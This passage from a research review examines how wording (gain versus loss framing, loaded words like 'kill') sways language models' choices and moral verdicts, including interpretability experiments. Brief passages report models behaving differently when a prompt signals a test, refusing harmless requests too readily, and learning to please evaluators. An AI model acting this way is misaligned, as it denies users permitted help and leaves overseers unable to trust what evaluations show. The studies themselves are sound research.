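| People, original problem (one third) | 28% | 78% |

When the sure option saved less than half, as in the original problem, the effect was about as large as in the 1981 experiment. Most of the prompts used unfamiliar numbers, so GPT-3 can't have been repeating a memorised text word for word. But it could still have recognised the famous problem from the disease, the sure option and the gamble.

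Recognising an experiment doesn't always lead a model to answer as people did. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CogGym*, gave models the materials of published psychology experiments and asked for the title of the source paper. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the exact title for 29 of 175 and Claude Opus 4.7 for 5. They found no significant correlation between how close a model came to the right title and how well its answers matched people's (about 0.1 for each of the three models examined). But a model can know an experiment's result without knowing the paper's title, and few of these experiments are probably as widely discussed as the disease problem.

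### Naming and disguising the experiment

Bose's study of conformity also included a framing experiment to separate recall from sensitivity to wording. Bose named the psychological effect under study in the prompt for half of the conditions and presented the same choice as a routine task in the rest. Bose used both kinds of prompt with the textbook disease problem and with an invented logistics failure that had the same structure. The model, gpt-oss-120B, answered about 160 times under each frame in each condition.

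The table shows the wording shift for the sure option (gain minus loss), which was 0.50 for people in the original experiment.

| | Textbook content | Invented content |
|---|---|---|
| Disguised as a routine task | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Named as an experiment | 0.62 | 0.79 |

With the name and the textbook problem, the model chose the sure programme 99.4% of the time under gain wording and 37.5% under loss wording.

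These results rule out the explanation that the model was recalling the published percentages. Recall should produce the largest effect on the textbook problem, but the effect was larger on invented content. The conformity experiment shows the pattern recall would produce. When the prompt named that experiment and described the model as warm and cooperative, Llama 3.3 70B went along with the group in 46.2% of trials with the textbook lines but only 3.8% with invented symbols.

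Bose describes two remaining explanations. The model may have learned a general script, in which people in a framing experiment take the sure gain and gamble on the loss, and may follow it whenever the prompt names such an experiment. Or it may behave differently because the prompt indicates that it is being tested. Bose proposes to distinguish these explanations by mislabeling the task, for example as an "anchoring study". The prompt would still present the task as an experiment, but the name would no longer trigger the framing script. Bose has not yet run this test.

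The name could also work as an instruction to show the effect. In another part of the study, however, naming the sunk-cost effect (the tendency to continue a failing project because of money already spent) did not make gpt-oss-120B show it at all. This counts against the simplest version of the idea, but those prompts also said outright that the project had poor prospects, which may have outweighed the name.

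Each content type had only one scenario, so the increase from 0.62 to 0.79 may come from some peculiarity of those two texts.

The near-zero effect in the disguised conditions also needs some caution, because the model chose the sure option almost every time under both wordings, and a preference that firm can hide some sensitivity to wording. A further condition, in which Bose described the model as sceptical and comfortable with disagreement, offers a partial check. There the model chose the sure option only about half the time on the disguised task, which left room for an effect in either direction. The effect was 0.04 on the textbook problem and −0.14 on the invented one, each with a margin of error of about 0.11. The human pattern still did not appear, though the added description may have changed how the model approached the whole task.

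When the prompt named the experiment, the same description reversed the effect, to −0.32 on the textbook problem and −0.46 on the invented one. A model that has learned the expected result and been told that it likes to disagree might well answer the opposite way, so the reversal fits the idea of a learned script better than that of an ordinary reaction to gains and losses.

### When choices hide a change in probability

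*Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues, 2026) reports an October 2026 experiment on Jev, a TypeSafe model that returns a choice and a probability for each option instead of text. The experiment shows how much a stable choice can conceal. On the original disease problem, Jev chose the sure programme in all 500 responses under gain wording and in 97% under loss wording, a shift of 0.03 when measured by its choices.

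The probabilities changed far more. Loss wording raised the average probability of the gamble by 34.3 percentage points. Jev always picks the option with the higher probability, so its choice changes only when the sure programme falls below 50%. For two options, its reported confidence is twice the higher probability minus one. That confidence fell from about 90% to between 16% and 25%, so the probability of the sure programme fell from roughly 95% to roughly 60%. Software that acted automatically only above 80% would have treated the two wordings differently, even though the choice was the same.

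An ordinary language model samples its answer from its probabilities, so repeated runs would reveal a change as large as Jev's. But they could easily miss a change from 99.9% to 99%, so the disguised results for gpt-oss-120B don't prove that wording has no effect on it.

On an edited version of the problem, loss wording lowered the probability Jev gave the gamble by 10.7 points, the opposite direction from the original, and Jev chose the sure option in all 1,000 responses. A general tendency to take risks to avoid losses should have raised the probability in both versions, so the shift on the original may depend on how familiar that problem is. With only one edited version, however, some other difference between the texts could be responsible.

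In another task in the same study, testing only the well-known version of a question would have hidden Jev's errors. Jev had to judge which is more probable, that a person has a certain occupation, or that the person has that occupation and also belongs to an activist group. The first can't be less probable than the second. Imperatrice and colleagues report that Jev answered the well-known version correctly in all 500 responses and an edited version incorrectly in all 500. Across 30 further scenarios, it was wrong 54% of the time.

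### Six models without the experiment's name

In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) found large framing effects in November 2026 without naming the experiment. Each of their four scenarios put 600 units at risk: people in an outbreak, thousands of dollars in a reserve fund, pieces of city equipment in a storm, or hectares of forest in a wildfire. The sure option kept a third of them, and the gamble kept either all or none. Every scenario appeared in both gain and loss wording.

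In some conditions, the model could first read up to two, three or four of seven information cards on topics such as cost, timing and the worst case. The gaps in the table are wording shifts for the sure option, in percentage points.

| Model | Sure choices without cards, gain / loss | Gap without cards | Gap with 2 cards | Gap with 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84% / 5% | 79 | 44 | 32 |
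| Qwen3 235B | 98% / 28% | 69 | 2 | 10 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% / 38% | 62 | 11 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 83% / 23% | 60 | 36 | 66 |
| GPT-4o | 100% / 59% | 41 | 15 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% / 70% | 27 | 17 | 7 |

Without cards, four of the six gaps were larger than the one in the original human experiment. A shortcut for "die" can't fully explain these gaps, because only the outbreak scenario mentions deaths. The other three scenarios describe things as "lost", and each model's gap was also large in a comparison that left out the "die" wording. A shortcut would have to cover other loss words too. The models were also choosing an option, not judging whether it was morally right.

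The gap without cards also varied across three wordings of the same scenarios, by 7 to 50 points depending on the model. So a result from one wording is a poor estimate of a model's general sensitivity.

All six gaps were smaller with two cards than with none, but this isn't good evidence that more information makes a model less sensitive to framing. Most of the added details counted against the gamble, so a model that gambled under loss wording could have switched to the sure option because of them without becoming less sensitive to wording. The cards also restated some outcomes in the opposite wording, and the prompts with cards used a different format. For GPT-4o mini, the gap was larger with four cards than with none.

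Most of the gap that remained in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o came from one text, the outbreak in which "400 people will die for certain". With cards, these models chose the sure option in that text only 73% and 66% of the time, compared with at least 96.7% in every other version. This text is the closest to the famous problem and the only one that mentions people dying. Chandramouli and Gernand point out that the models could be responding to either feature, but did not test which.

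### Why the two studies disagree

Bose's disguised tasks produced almost no framing effect, while Chandramouli and Gernand's unnamed scenarios produced large ones. The studies used different models, and the most important difference may be whether the models reasoned. Bose tested gpt-oss-120B, which belongs to a family of reasoning models; *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) includes the smaller gpt-oss-20B in its study of such models. Chandramouli and Gernand tested no reasoning models, turned off Gemini's reasoning and asked for a single letter.

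Their scenarios were also less disguised than Bose's. The prompt told the model at the start that it was "a participant in a decision-making study", and the numbers (600, 200, 400 and one in three) were those of the original problem, so a model could have recognised the experiment without being given its name. GPT-4.1's rates of 100% and 38% are almost identical to those of gpt-oss-120B when the prompt named the experiment. These are different models, so the match may be a coincidence, but we would expect it if mentioning a study had much the same effect as naming the experiment.

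The choice of scenarios could also matter, since Bose used one text for each type of content and the gaps in the larger study varied a great deal between texts. The obvious next experiment is to test the same models on both sets of scenarios, with and without reasoning and with and without the sentence about a study. For now, neither result can be generalized to all language models.

### Does reasoning remove the effect?

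Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, compared how 20 models and 360 people chose between simple lotteries. One choice was between an 80% chance of winning $5,000 and winning $3,500 for certain. The loss version changed the winnings to losses of the same amounts. The models fell into two groups. Reasoning models, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, nearly always chose the option with the better average payoff. Conversational models, such as GPT-4.1, did so much less reliably, and their choices depended on the order of the options and on whether they were asked for an explanation.

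The difference between the two groups seems to come from training in mathematical reasoning. Among open-weight models from the same families, the versions with this training were in the first group and the others were in the second. Ge and colleagues also examined the Olmo models at several stages of training and suspect that most of the difference arises in the first stage of fine-tuning.

They conclude that conversational models are sensitive to gain and loss framing and that reasoning models are not. This is a different kind of sensitivity from the one in the disease problem. Winning $3,500 and losing $3,500 are different facts, so the two versions are not a same-facts pair, and a consistent decision-maker should often reverse its choice. Ge and colleagues therefore define consistency so that a reversal earns a high score:

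frame consistency = 1 − average of |P(option | gain) − (1 − P(option | loss))|

Applied to the lottery above, the formula gives these scores:

| Pattern of choices | Takes the sure gain | Takes the sure loss | Frame consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the better average payoff | 0% | 100% | 1 |
| Takes the sure gain but gambles to avoid the sure loss | 100% | 0% | 1 |
| Always picks the sure amount | 100% | 100% | 0 |

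The second row is the pattern that prospect theory predicts for people, and it receives a perfect score. A low score shows only that a model didn't reverse its choice. The reasoning models belong in the first row, because their choices correlated at 0.86 or higher with those of a perfect payoff maximiser. The experiment is good evidence that they calculate payoffs, but it doesn't show how they would respond to two descriptions of the same outcome.

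#### Less bias, or a recognised equivalence

Calculation is enough to choose between the lottery options because one has a better average payoff. In the disease problem, both programmes save 200 people on average, so calculation doesn't favour either one, though it can show the model that "200 will be saved" and "400 will die" describe the same outcome.

A reasoning model could therefore become consistent in two ways. It might translate each description into a common form, such as 200 alive and 400 dead, and decide from that. Or reasoning might weaken the influence of wording more generally. Translation would help only when the model can work out that two descriptions match. That is easy with numbers out of 600, but arithmetic won't help with "kill one person" and "end one person's life". A general weakening should reduce wording effects in both cases. The lottery results fit either account,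 so telling them apart would require testing reasoning models on reworded moral dilemmas without numbers.

*More or Less Wrong* (2025) found that the phrasing of a question pushed models towards errors in a particular direction even in simple numerical comparisons, where the right answer was "more", "less" or "equal".

Reasoning could also leave the effect in place. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) points out that bias should shrink as a model reasons more if reasoning works as careful thought supposedly does in people. In *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk*, Payne (2025) ran Claude Sonnet 4 with and without reasoning on invented stories whose three options had the same expected value. The table shows how much more risk the model took in the loss version than in the gain version, on a scale from 0 (the safest choice) to 2 (the riskiest).

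| Story | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Championship game | +1.80 | +1.68 |
| Border dispute | +0.64 | +0.56 |
| Maritime crisis | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Trade route | +0.08 | +0.08 |
| Business merger | +0.08 | −0.24 |
| Career change | −0.56 | −0.60 |

Reasoning made little difference in most stories. The effect varied greatly from story to story and reversed in the career story, where all five of Payne's models took less risk in the loss version. When Payne removed the stories and gave two models only the mathematics, the effect disappeared.

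But these stories change the facts along with the wording. In the championship game story, the score is tied in the gain version, but in the loss version the team is 15 points behind with two minutes left, and a sensible coach would take more risk. Reasoning should not remove a response to a real difference, so the fact that it didn't here is weak evidence about framing effects in the strict sense.

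A model's written reasoning may also just elaborate on a decision it was already going to make. In experiments on refusals, *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* found that reasoning mostly continued in the direction the model had started. Turning reasoning on made three models comply too readily and gpt-oss-20B refuse too readily, and no model consistently improved on both harmful and harmless requests. These were small models making a different kind of decision, but the result is a reason not to assume that a model has reconsidered its first reaction just because it reasons.

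### Few tests of the human boundary conditions

There is little evidence on whether current models share the boundary conditions of the human effect. A limited search found no dedicated test of the word "exactly" or of descriptions that state both outcomes, and it found no better evidence for the other rows of the table.

| Change to the problem | Effect in people | Evidence from models |
|---|---|---|
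| Write "exactly 200" | Remains | It remained in GPT-3; no separate result for current models |
| State both outcomes of the sure programme | Shrinks | Gaps were usually smaller when cards restated the outcomes, but the cards also favoured the sure option |
| Remove the zero outcome from the gamble | Disappears or nearly disappears | None in these studies |
| Leave only the zero outcome | Grows | None in these studies |
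| Describe the sure programme only as "not saved" or "not die" | Reverses | None in these studies |
| Ask for reasons | Shrinks in some experiments | One-sentence explanations moved most models towards the better payoff, but in lotteries |
| Use another language | Disputed | Smaller in French than in English for five models, but in one story that also changed the facts |

The first row comes from Jones and Steinhardt, whose prompts said "Exactly 200 people will be saved" or "Exactly 400 people will die". GPT-3 still chose the gamble much more often under the second wording, so it can't simply have been reading the numbers as "at least". But it could have produced the same result by recalling the experiment or by using a shortcut based on the words "saved" and "die". Chandramouli and Gernand used "exactly" in two of their paraphrases, but did not report the results for those two separately.

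The three missing tests would be more informative because a humanlike effect and a shortcut for those words predict different results in them. Chandramouli and Gernand's gambles always stated the zero outcome, so the large gaps they found fit both explanations. Their scenarios and code are public, and removing the zero outcome would take one small edit to each text.

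## What the model's internal components respond to

A model's verdict may not show how the model reached it. Suppose a model approves of pulling the lever when the prompt states that this "will kill nobody". It may have combined the two words correctly, or "kill" may have pushed it towards "no" while "nobody" pushed it back by the same amount. In the second case, the model could still answer wrongly when a prompt cancels "kill" in a less familiar way.

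When a model's parameters are public, researchers can record the numbers inside the model and change some of them to see how the answer changes. This work has shown a good deal about how small models reach moral verdicts, and how easily a response to a word can be mistaken for a response to morality. No one seems to have tested the words "kill" and "save" themselves in this way yet.

### Following one difference through a model

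Each layer of a model has attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and small units called *neurons*, which then transform the hidden state. Researchers use *activation patching* to find out which of these parts an answer depends on. They save one part's output while the model processes one prompt, then insert it while the model processes a slightly different prompt.

Liga and colleagues use pairs such as "Comforting a crying child at the playground is morally" and "Mocking a crying child at the playground is morally". They score the model's next word by adding up the probabilities of 14 approving words, such as "right", and subtracting those of 14 disapproving words, such as "wrong". With invented scores, the procedure for one attention head goes like this:

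1. The model processes the "comforting" version and scores 0.55. The researchers save the output of every head.
2. The model processes the "mocking" version and scores −0.45, so the gap between the versions is 1.00.
3. The model processes the "mocking" version again, but the researchers replace the output of one head with the output they saved from the "comforting" version. The score rises to −0.34, so the effect of this head is 0.11.
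4. The researchers repeat the third step for every other head. Llama-3.2-1B, the smallest model in the study, has 512.

They then express each effect as a share of the total:

share of a head = |effect of that head| ÷ sum of |effect| over all heads

If the effects in the example add up to 3.3, this head's share is about 3%. The total can exceed the gap because the researchers measure each head while all the others work normally.

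The result shows that the head carries information that differs between comforting and mocking, and that the model's answer depends on it. The result doesn't show what that information is. The head might respond to cruelty, to anything bad, or to the word "mocking".

Patching also doesn't show whether the head is necessary, since other heads may carry the same information. To test that, researchers replace the head's output with its average over many prompts and measure how much of the gap disappears.

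A different method describes the hidden state itself. A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate program that learns to approximate a hidden state *h* as a weighted sum of vectors from a large set:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + b

Each vector *d* is a *feature*, its weight *f* measures how active the feature is, and *b* is a constant. The program is "sparse" because only a few weights are nonzero at any time. One of the sets that Liga and colleagues trained for Llama-3.2-1B has 16,384 features, of which 64 are active at once. Researchers usually name a feature after the texts that activate it most strongly, but those texts may share a word as well as an idea.

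### Heads that serve every kind of judgment

Liga and colleagues wanted to know whether the heads that shift moral verdicts respond to moral content, to judgments of any kind, or to the word "morally". Their raters had approved 227 pairs. Of these, 80 were moral, 107 concerned other norms, and 40 described things, such as a harvest after steady rain or severe drought. The other norms were prudence, etiquette, taste and the use of evidence. One prudence pair contrasts inspecting a tent before a camping trip with forgetting it. The raters also scored how far each difference was a moral matter, on a scale from 0 to 3. The moral pairs averaged 2.8 and the pairs about other norms averaged 0.2.

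The 14 open models came from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families and had 1 to 14 billion parameters. Every phrase appeared in two versions, one ending in "is morally" and the other in "is". Both versions began with the same two sentences, which called a sunny day good and a flat tyre bad, so that the model would continue with a verdict even without the word "morally".

In each model, the researchers had already used an older set of pairs to pick the ten heads that seemed most specific to morality. Each possibility predicts a different result for these heads on the new pairs:

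| What the heads respond to | Share with "morally" | Share without "morally" |
|---|---|---|
| Moral content | Larger for moral pairs than for other norms | Larger for moral pairs than for other norms |
| Judgments of any kind | About equal for moral pairs and other norms | About equal for moral pairs and other norms |
| The word "morally" | Large for every kind of pair | No larger than for randomly chosen heads |

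The results are consistent with the heads responding to judgments of any kind, not just moral ones. The ratio of the heads' share on moral pairs to their share on pairs about other norms was 1.00 (97.5% confidence interval 0.92 to 1.07) with "morally" in the prompt and 0.90 (0.84 to 0.96) without it. When the word was absent, the heads' share was still four to five times that of ten random heads, so they were not just responding to that word.

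These heads respond even when no one's conduct is at issue. Liga and colleagues wrote other pairs in which something good or bad happens to a person, such as winning or losing a raffle. Without the word "morally", the heads' share was as large on these pairs as on pairs about prudence or manners. They seem to be part of a general system for telling good from bad.

Averaging out the ten chosen heads removed a median of 23% of the gap on moral pairs with "morally" in the prompt and 18% without it. On the other norms, it removed 28% and 21%, respectively. Averaging out random sets of ten heads removed about 1% on average, although in four of the 14 models at least one random set removed as much of the gap on moral pairs as the chosen heads did.

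The researchers also tested the model on 400 short scenarios from ETHICS, an existing collection that labels acts as acceptable (such as training an enormous dog to shake hands with people) or unacceptable. Without the ten heads, the difference between the average scores of acceptable and unacceptable scenarios shrank by a median of 37% to 39%, depending on the prompt, compared with 1% to 3% for random heads. So the ten heads also affect the model's scores on text that the researchers did not write.

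The models could still distinguish most acceptable scenarios from unacceptable ones. With one prompt, the chance that a random acceptable scenario would score higher than a random unacceptable one fell only from 0.90 to 0.86. Other parts of the model must therefore also contribute substantially to the verdict.

The heads also mattered less when the model had to choose between "Option A" and "Option B". In that format, they had a larger effect than every random set in only 6 of the 14 models on moral pairs. The evidence is therefore strongest for answers in words like "right" and "wrong", and some models may rely on different components when they pick a letter.

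The models contain information about which norm is at stake. After a few examples, they completed "is a matter of" with a word for the right norm 81% to 92% of the time. In seven of the eight smaller models that Liga and colleagues examined, interfering with the part of the hidden state that represents this information weakened moral verdicts by 2% to 11%, and other verdicts by less or not at all. Moral verdicts therefore depend mostly on processes that the models also use for other verdicts, and slightly on information that the matter is moral.

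If larger models are organised in the same way, the effect of wording on their moral verdicts may not have a specifically moral cause. A model that reacts to loaded words when it judges a killing might also react to them when it judges a business plan.

### Features that follow the word "morally"

The sparse autoencoder features gave a different result. Liga and colleagues first looked for features that separated moral prompts from neutral ones, and found between 37 and 222 in each of 14 sets, which covered seven of the models. The moral prompts ended in "is morally", while most of the neutral ones ended in "is typically". To see which difference mattered, the researchers swapped the endings in Llama-3.2-1B and measured the average activity of 91 of these features:

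| Content | Ending in "morally" | Neutral ending, such as "typically" |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | 0.150 | 0.007 |
| Neutral | 0.096 | 0.001 |

The features were far more active for a neutral phrase ending in "morally" than for a moral phrase without that word. Someone who saw only the top left and bottom right figures would conclude that the features responded to moral content.

The new pairs confirmed this in all 14 sets. When every phrase ended in "morally", the features were 70% to 99% as active for descriptions of things as for moral acts. Without the word, their activity on moral acts fell to between 1% and 33% of its former level.

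Other words in the same position had a weaker effect. In the deeper layers, activity on moral pairs was typically about 79% as high with "ethically" as with "morally", 50% with "socially" and 31% with "logically". Putting "Morally speaking" at the start of the sentence barely raised activity above its level without any of these words. The features therefore respond mostly to the word at the position where the researchers read the hidden state, and most strongly to moral words.

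The models may still represent and use moral content, since the sparse autoencoders could easily have missed it. The autoencoders approximated each hidden state fairly well but captured little of the difference between the two versions of a pair. With "morally" in the prompt, 13 of the 14 sets reproduced that difference less accurately than a guess of no difference would.

### Three ways to mistake a component for a moral one

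Liga and colleagues found three errors in their own early analyses that made components look more specific to morality than they were. The same errors could affect a search for components that respond to "kill".

In Llama-3.2-1B, 442 of the 512 heads had a significantly larger raw effect on moral pairs than on neutral ones. This doesn't show that those heads specialize in moral content, because the effects of all heads together were 2.25 times as large on the moral pairs. Using each head's share of the total effect corrects for this difference, because it compares the head with the others on the same pair.

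Another error is to use control prompts with different wording around the phrase. The early search found 4 to 18 times as many features separating moral prompts from neutral ones as separating moral prompts from prompts about other norms. The comparison with neutral prompts had mostly counted features that responded to the ending "is morally", which the moral prompts and those about other norms shared but the neutral prompts lacked. The higher count therefore wasn't evidence that most features represented judgments of conduct in general, as it had first appeared to be.

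It is also a mistake to choose components and test them on the same pairs, because the search picks out heads or features whose values on those pairs are high partly by chance. Two early measures of how specific the top features were to morality were about 18 and 20, but fell to 1.9 and 1.5 after the researchers allowed for this selection.

Testing on fresh pairs removes most of this problem, but heads chosen on any kind of pair may still slightly favour that kind. Liga and colleagues therefore also chose heads on half of the pairs about other norms and tested them on the rest. With "morally" in the prompt, heads chosen on moral pairs favoured moral pairs by a factor of 1.04, and heads chosen on other norms favoured those by 1.01, so neither set was specialised for its own kind of pair.

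### Other searches for moral neurons, features and directions

Most earlier searches used controls that cannot separate moral content from vocabulary. Liga and colleagues describe several of these searches. Schacht and Lanquillon (2025) looked for neurons whose activity differed between moral and immoral statements, with neutral statements as the control. Su and colleagues (2025) compared opposite descriptions of a value. Li and colleagues (2026) picked features that correlated with the moral labels of a collection of texts. In each case, the compared texts can differ in their words as well as their moral content, so the search could select a component that only detected words like "cruel".

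A further weakness is that Dasdan and colleagues labeled neurons as related to ethics based on descriptions that a program wrote from each neuron's activity. Their trolley prompts kept the choice between one life and five fixed while changing the switching mechanism or the identity of the people. This is a useful control for the dilemma, but it does not show whether a neuron with an ethics label responds to the dilemma or to words such as "moral" and "harm".

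In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) used a better comparison, contrasting scenarios about five moral themes (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity) with violations of social conventions in the same format. For each theme, they subtracted the average hidden state for the convention violations from the average for the moral scenarios. The result is a *direction*, which researchers can compare with a hidden state or add to it, as Sauter and Schirmer did with their steering vector.

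Adding these directions to the hidden states of 14 models changed the models' answers to a moral questionnaire in proportion to the amount added, in 68 of 70 combinations of model and theme. This is good evidence that the directions affect answers, but a direction that represented the vocabulary of suffering could have much the same effect. Scenarios about care can mention pain and injury more often than scenarios about bad manners do, and questionnaire items about care use similar words. Comparing moral scenarios with social conventions controls for the presence of a broken rule, but not for the words that describe it.

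In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) used *linear probes*, simple classifiers trained to recognise moral sentences from a model's hidden states. Each moral sentence had a neutral counterpart of similar length, structure and topic. Reblitz-Richardson trained a separate probe for each of six moral themes, and each probe gave a direction in the hidden states. The average similarity between these directions was 0.26, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated, compared with 0.013 for a set of non-moral concepts.

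The six moral directions therefore have something in common, but it may not be morality. Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that it could be emotional intensity, which the experiment did not control for. It could also be vocabulary, because a neutral sentence on the same topic would normally still lack the loaded verb of its moral counterpart.

*When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) controls for vocabulary most directly. It uses pairs of sentences that contain the same morally loaded verb and differ only in words that reveal little about morality on their own. A classifier based only on which words were present was right roughly 60% of the time. A probe trained on the model's hidden states did 20 to 28 percentage points better than such classifiers, so the hidden states must contain moral information that comes from how the words combine.

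A probe shows what information is available, but not whether the model uses it. For example, a classifier in Liga and colleagues' study could identify which of five norms a pair concerned 83% of the time from the output of their ten chosen heads. It did equally well with ten random heads, although the verdict depended far less on those.

Tests that intervene on a model's components can also mislead without closely matched controls. In four Llama models, Liga and colleagues found a few hundred neurons that seemed specific to morality. When they replaced these neurons' activity with its average, the models' preference for the better act fell by 5% to 9% on moral pairs and hardly changed on the other pairs.

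They then wrote matched cases that differed only in who bore the consequences, such as driving off without fastening "your child's seatbelt" or "your own seatbelt". In Llama-3.2-1B, the same neurons mattered about equally for the moral cases (5.9%) and the prudential ones (5.4%). The neurons seemed to respond to the kind of situation, not to whether it was a moral matter.

Loaded vocabulary did not fully explain these neurons' role either. In two of the Llama models, they still had a specific effect on moral pairs whose two versions differed only in a neutral word, such as "with" and "without".

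Researchers could test more directly whether a feature responds to trigger words by adapting a method from *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026). The method inserts the words most associated with a feature into unrelated text, and classes the feature as driven by words if its activity rises by at least 0.8 standard deviations. To test a feature that seems to represent killing, researchers could insert "kill" and "murder" into a recipe. A large rise in activity would suggest that the feature detects vocabulary, but researchers would still need to remove the feature to find out whether it affects the model's verdicts.

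### Testing "kill" and "save" inside the scenario

The experiments by Liga and colleagues do not show whether "kill" or "save" in a scenario acts as a trigger word. They added and removed the word "morally", which is part of the question, so a feature that depends on it may only reflect what kind of answer should come next. The words that differ within a pair, such as "comforting" and "mocking", describe the act, but they also change what happened to the child. A head that carries the difference could therefore be responding to either the word or the event.

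A side observation suggests how a trigger word might affect the model's internal processing. The researchers applied the model's final step to the hidden state at each layer, which gives a provisional verdict before processing is complete. For acceptable acts, this verdict often shifted towards disapproving words in the late layers and then shifted back. Without "morally" in the prompt, the shift was two to four times as large for moral pairs as for other norms in several of the larger models.

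Descriptions of morally acceptable acts can contain negative words, as in "stealing medicine for a dying child". When Liga and colleagues controlled for the most negative word in each phrase, about half of the difference between moral pairs and other norms disappeared. But phrases with more negative words did not consistently show larger swings, which counts against a purely lexical explanation. The researchers leave the cause open and base no conclusions on the observation.

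#### The closest existing experiment

In *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance*, Huang, Padó and Weeber (2026) patched activations between differently worded versions of the same political statement in four Gemma and Qwen models. One statement was that event organisers "should be able to request a vaccination certificate upon entry". A reworded version began, "What the organizers of events should be able to request is". The models rated their agreement from 1 to 7. In the smaller Gemma model, rewordings that kept the meaning typically changed the rating by 0.63 to 1.23 points, compared with 0.24 to 0.42 points between repeats of the same prompt.

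The researchers then copied activity from the original statement into the reworded one and measured how much of the change in rating this undid. Copying at the last token in the middle and late layers worked best. This is little evidence about the cause, because by those layers the last token's hidden state probably contains much of the answer, and copying it would restore the original rating whatever had changed it. The experiment also doesn't test for trigger words, because the rewordings changed sentence structure but not emotional vocabulary.

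#### A patching experiment for the lever

The same method could test the lever dilemma. Researchers would need an open model that answers differently when pulling the lever "will save five people" and when it "will kill one person", and a large set of similar dilemmas. The experiment would have four steps:

1. On half of the dilemmas, run the "kill" version while copying the output of one head at a time from the "save" version. Pick the ten heads with the largest shares.
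2. On the other half, test these heads on pairs that differ only in an idle word. In both versions, the lever "will save five people" and stands beside an old poster, which reads "Speed can kill" in one and "Speed can win" in the other.
3. Test the same heads on pairs that differ only in the frame, such as "will save five people" and "will end one person's life".
4. Repeat the second and third steps with ten random heads, and with ordinary paraphrases that change neither the frame nor the word.

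If the model uses a lexical shortcut, copying the heads' output from the "win" poster to the "kill" poster should make a yes more likely, while copying between versions that differ only in the frame should have little effect. If the model has acquired the human framing effect, copying between the frames should have the larger effect, and copying from "win" to "kill" should have little. The two versions in a pair need the same number of tokens so that the positions line up. Where that isn't possible, researchers can copy only at the last token, as Huang and colleagues did.

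Patching can also detect influences that cancel out. Suppose the model gives the same answer with both posters, but copying some heads' output makes a yes more likely and copying other heads' output makes it less likely. Then the word "kill" still influences the model, but something else in the model offsets the effect. The model might fail on a sentence where nothing offsets it.

Copying hidden states at particular words would show where the information travels. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) gives a simple example in which a model must repeat the subject of an earlier sentence, such as "linguist" or "actor". Copying the hidden state at that noun changes the answer in early layers, while copying it at the last token changes the answer in late layers.

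In the lever example, the hidden state at "kill" is the same in "kill one person" and "kill nobody", because these models process text from left to right and the state can reflect only that word and the ones before it. If the verdict depended on that state in the same way whatever came next, this would point to a shortcut. If the model had understood the sentence, its verdict should depend more on the hidden states of later tokens, where "kill" and "nobody" can combine.

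The results might be less clear in practice. If the heads that carry the lever verdict are used in judgments of every kind, they could respond to both the idle word and the frame, and researchers would have to compare the sizes of the two effects. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) warns that patching results depend on the choice of prompts, how much of the model researchers copy at once and how they score the answer. Researchers should therefore fix these choices in advance and check that the result holds under different ones.

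The experiment would also not rule out that the model reasonably infers the writer's disapproval from the wording. To test this, researchers could have people rate how disapproving the writer of each version seems, train a probe to predict those ratings from the model's hidden states, and then remove the direction the probe finds. If the wording no longer shifted the model's judgments, but the model still distinguished saving people from saving parcels, inference would become the better explanation.

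## What each explanation implies for alignment

Alignment means getting AI systems to behave as people want them to. The right response to a wording effect depends on its cause and on what the model is for. An inherited human framing effect is bad for someone who wants moral advice, but a psychologist who wants the model to stand in for research participants needs it to show that effect, at about the size found in people.

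One model may not suit both roles, adviser and simulated research participant. If developers train framing effects out of a chatbot, it will wrongly predict that voters answer two versions of a survey question the same way. In Bose's experiment, gpt-oss-120B came close to filling both roles, because it showed the framing effect only when the prompt named the experiment. But the effect was then larger than in people, so the model would still have misled a researcher. A simulated participant also shouldn't have habits that people lack, such as the lean towards "no" that chat training seems to add. A lexical shortcut is a fault in either role, because it produces answers that neither a good adviser nor a typical person would give.

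### If the model has inherited a human framing effect

Users of such a model get advice that depends on how they happen to describe their situation. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) measured how often advice changes in this way, using 240 decisions about health, money, education and careers, and legal or consumer rights. One version of each decision gave the chance of success, such as 60%, and another gave the matching 40% chance of failure. Seven models answered "yes", "no" or "uncertain".

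The answer changed in 32.4% of 6,644 matched sets, ranging from 21.6% for Qwen3-VL to 63.3% for GPT-4o mini. It switched between "yes" and "no" in only 0.6% of the sets, so a test that counted only full reversals would have missed almost the whole effect. Nearly all the other changes were from "uncertain" to "no" or from "yes" to "uncertain" when the prompt mentioned failure instead of success.

These were practical decisions rather than moral verdicts, and the experiment does not show why the wording mattered. The prompts describe a single option by its chance of success or failure. Sher and McKenzie found the best evidence of information leakage for this kind of description, so some of the changes could be reasonable inferences. But a patient who copies a failure rate from a leaflet did not choose the wording, so an adviser should not infer anything from the wording.

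To detect an inherited framing effect, evaluators have to compare the model's answers to different wordings of the same dilemma. Comparing its answers with people's would not expose the effect, whether the benchmark gives one wording or both, because the model agrees with people on each wording even though its two answers contradict each other.

More ratings of the same kind would entrench the framing effect. Suppose developers collect ratings on the disease problem, and people answer as they did in the original experiment. The 95% confidence interval for the 50-point difference between wordings would run from 38 to 62 points with 100 raters per wording, and from 49 to 51 with 10,000. The extra ratings reduce the random error but not the framing effect, so the model can learn the effect more precisely. Oh and Demberg note that training on human feedback has moved models towards human values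 but has also taught them to please evaluators.

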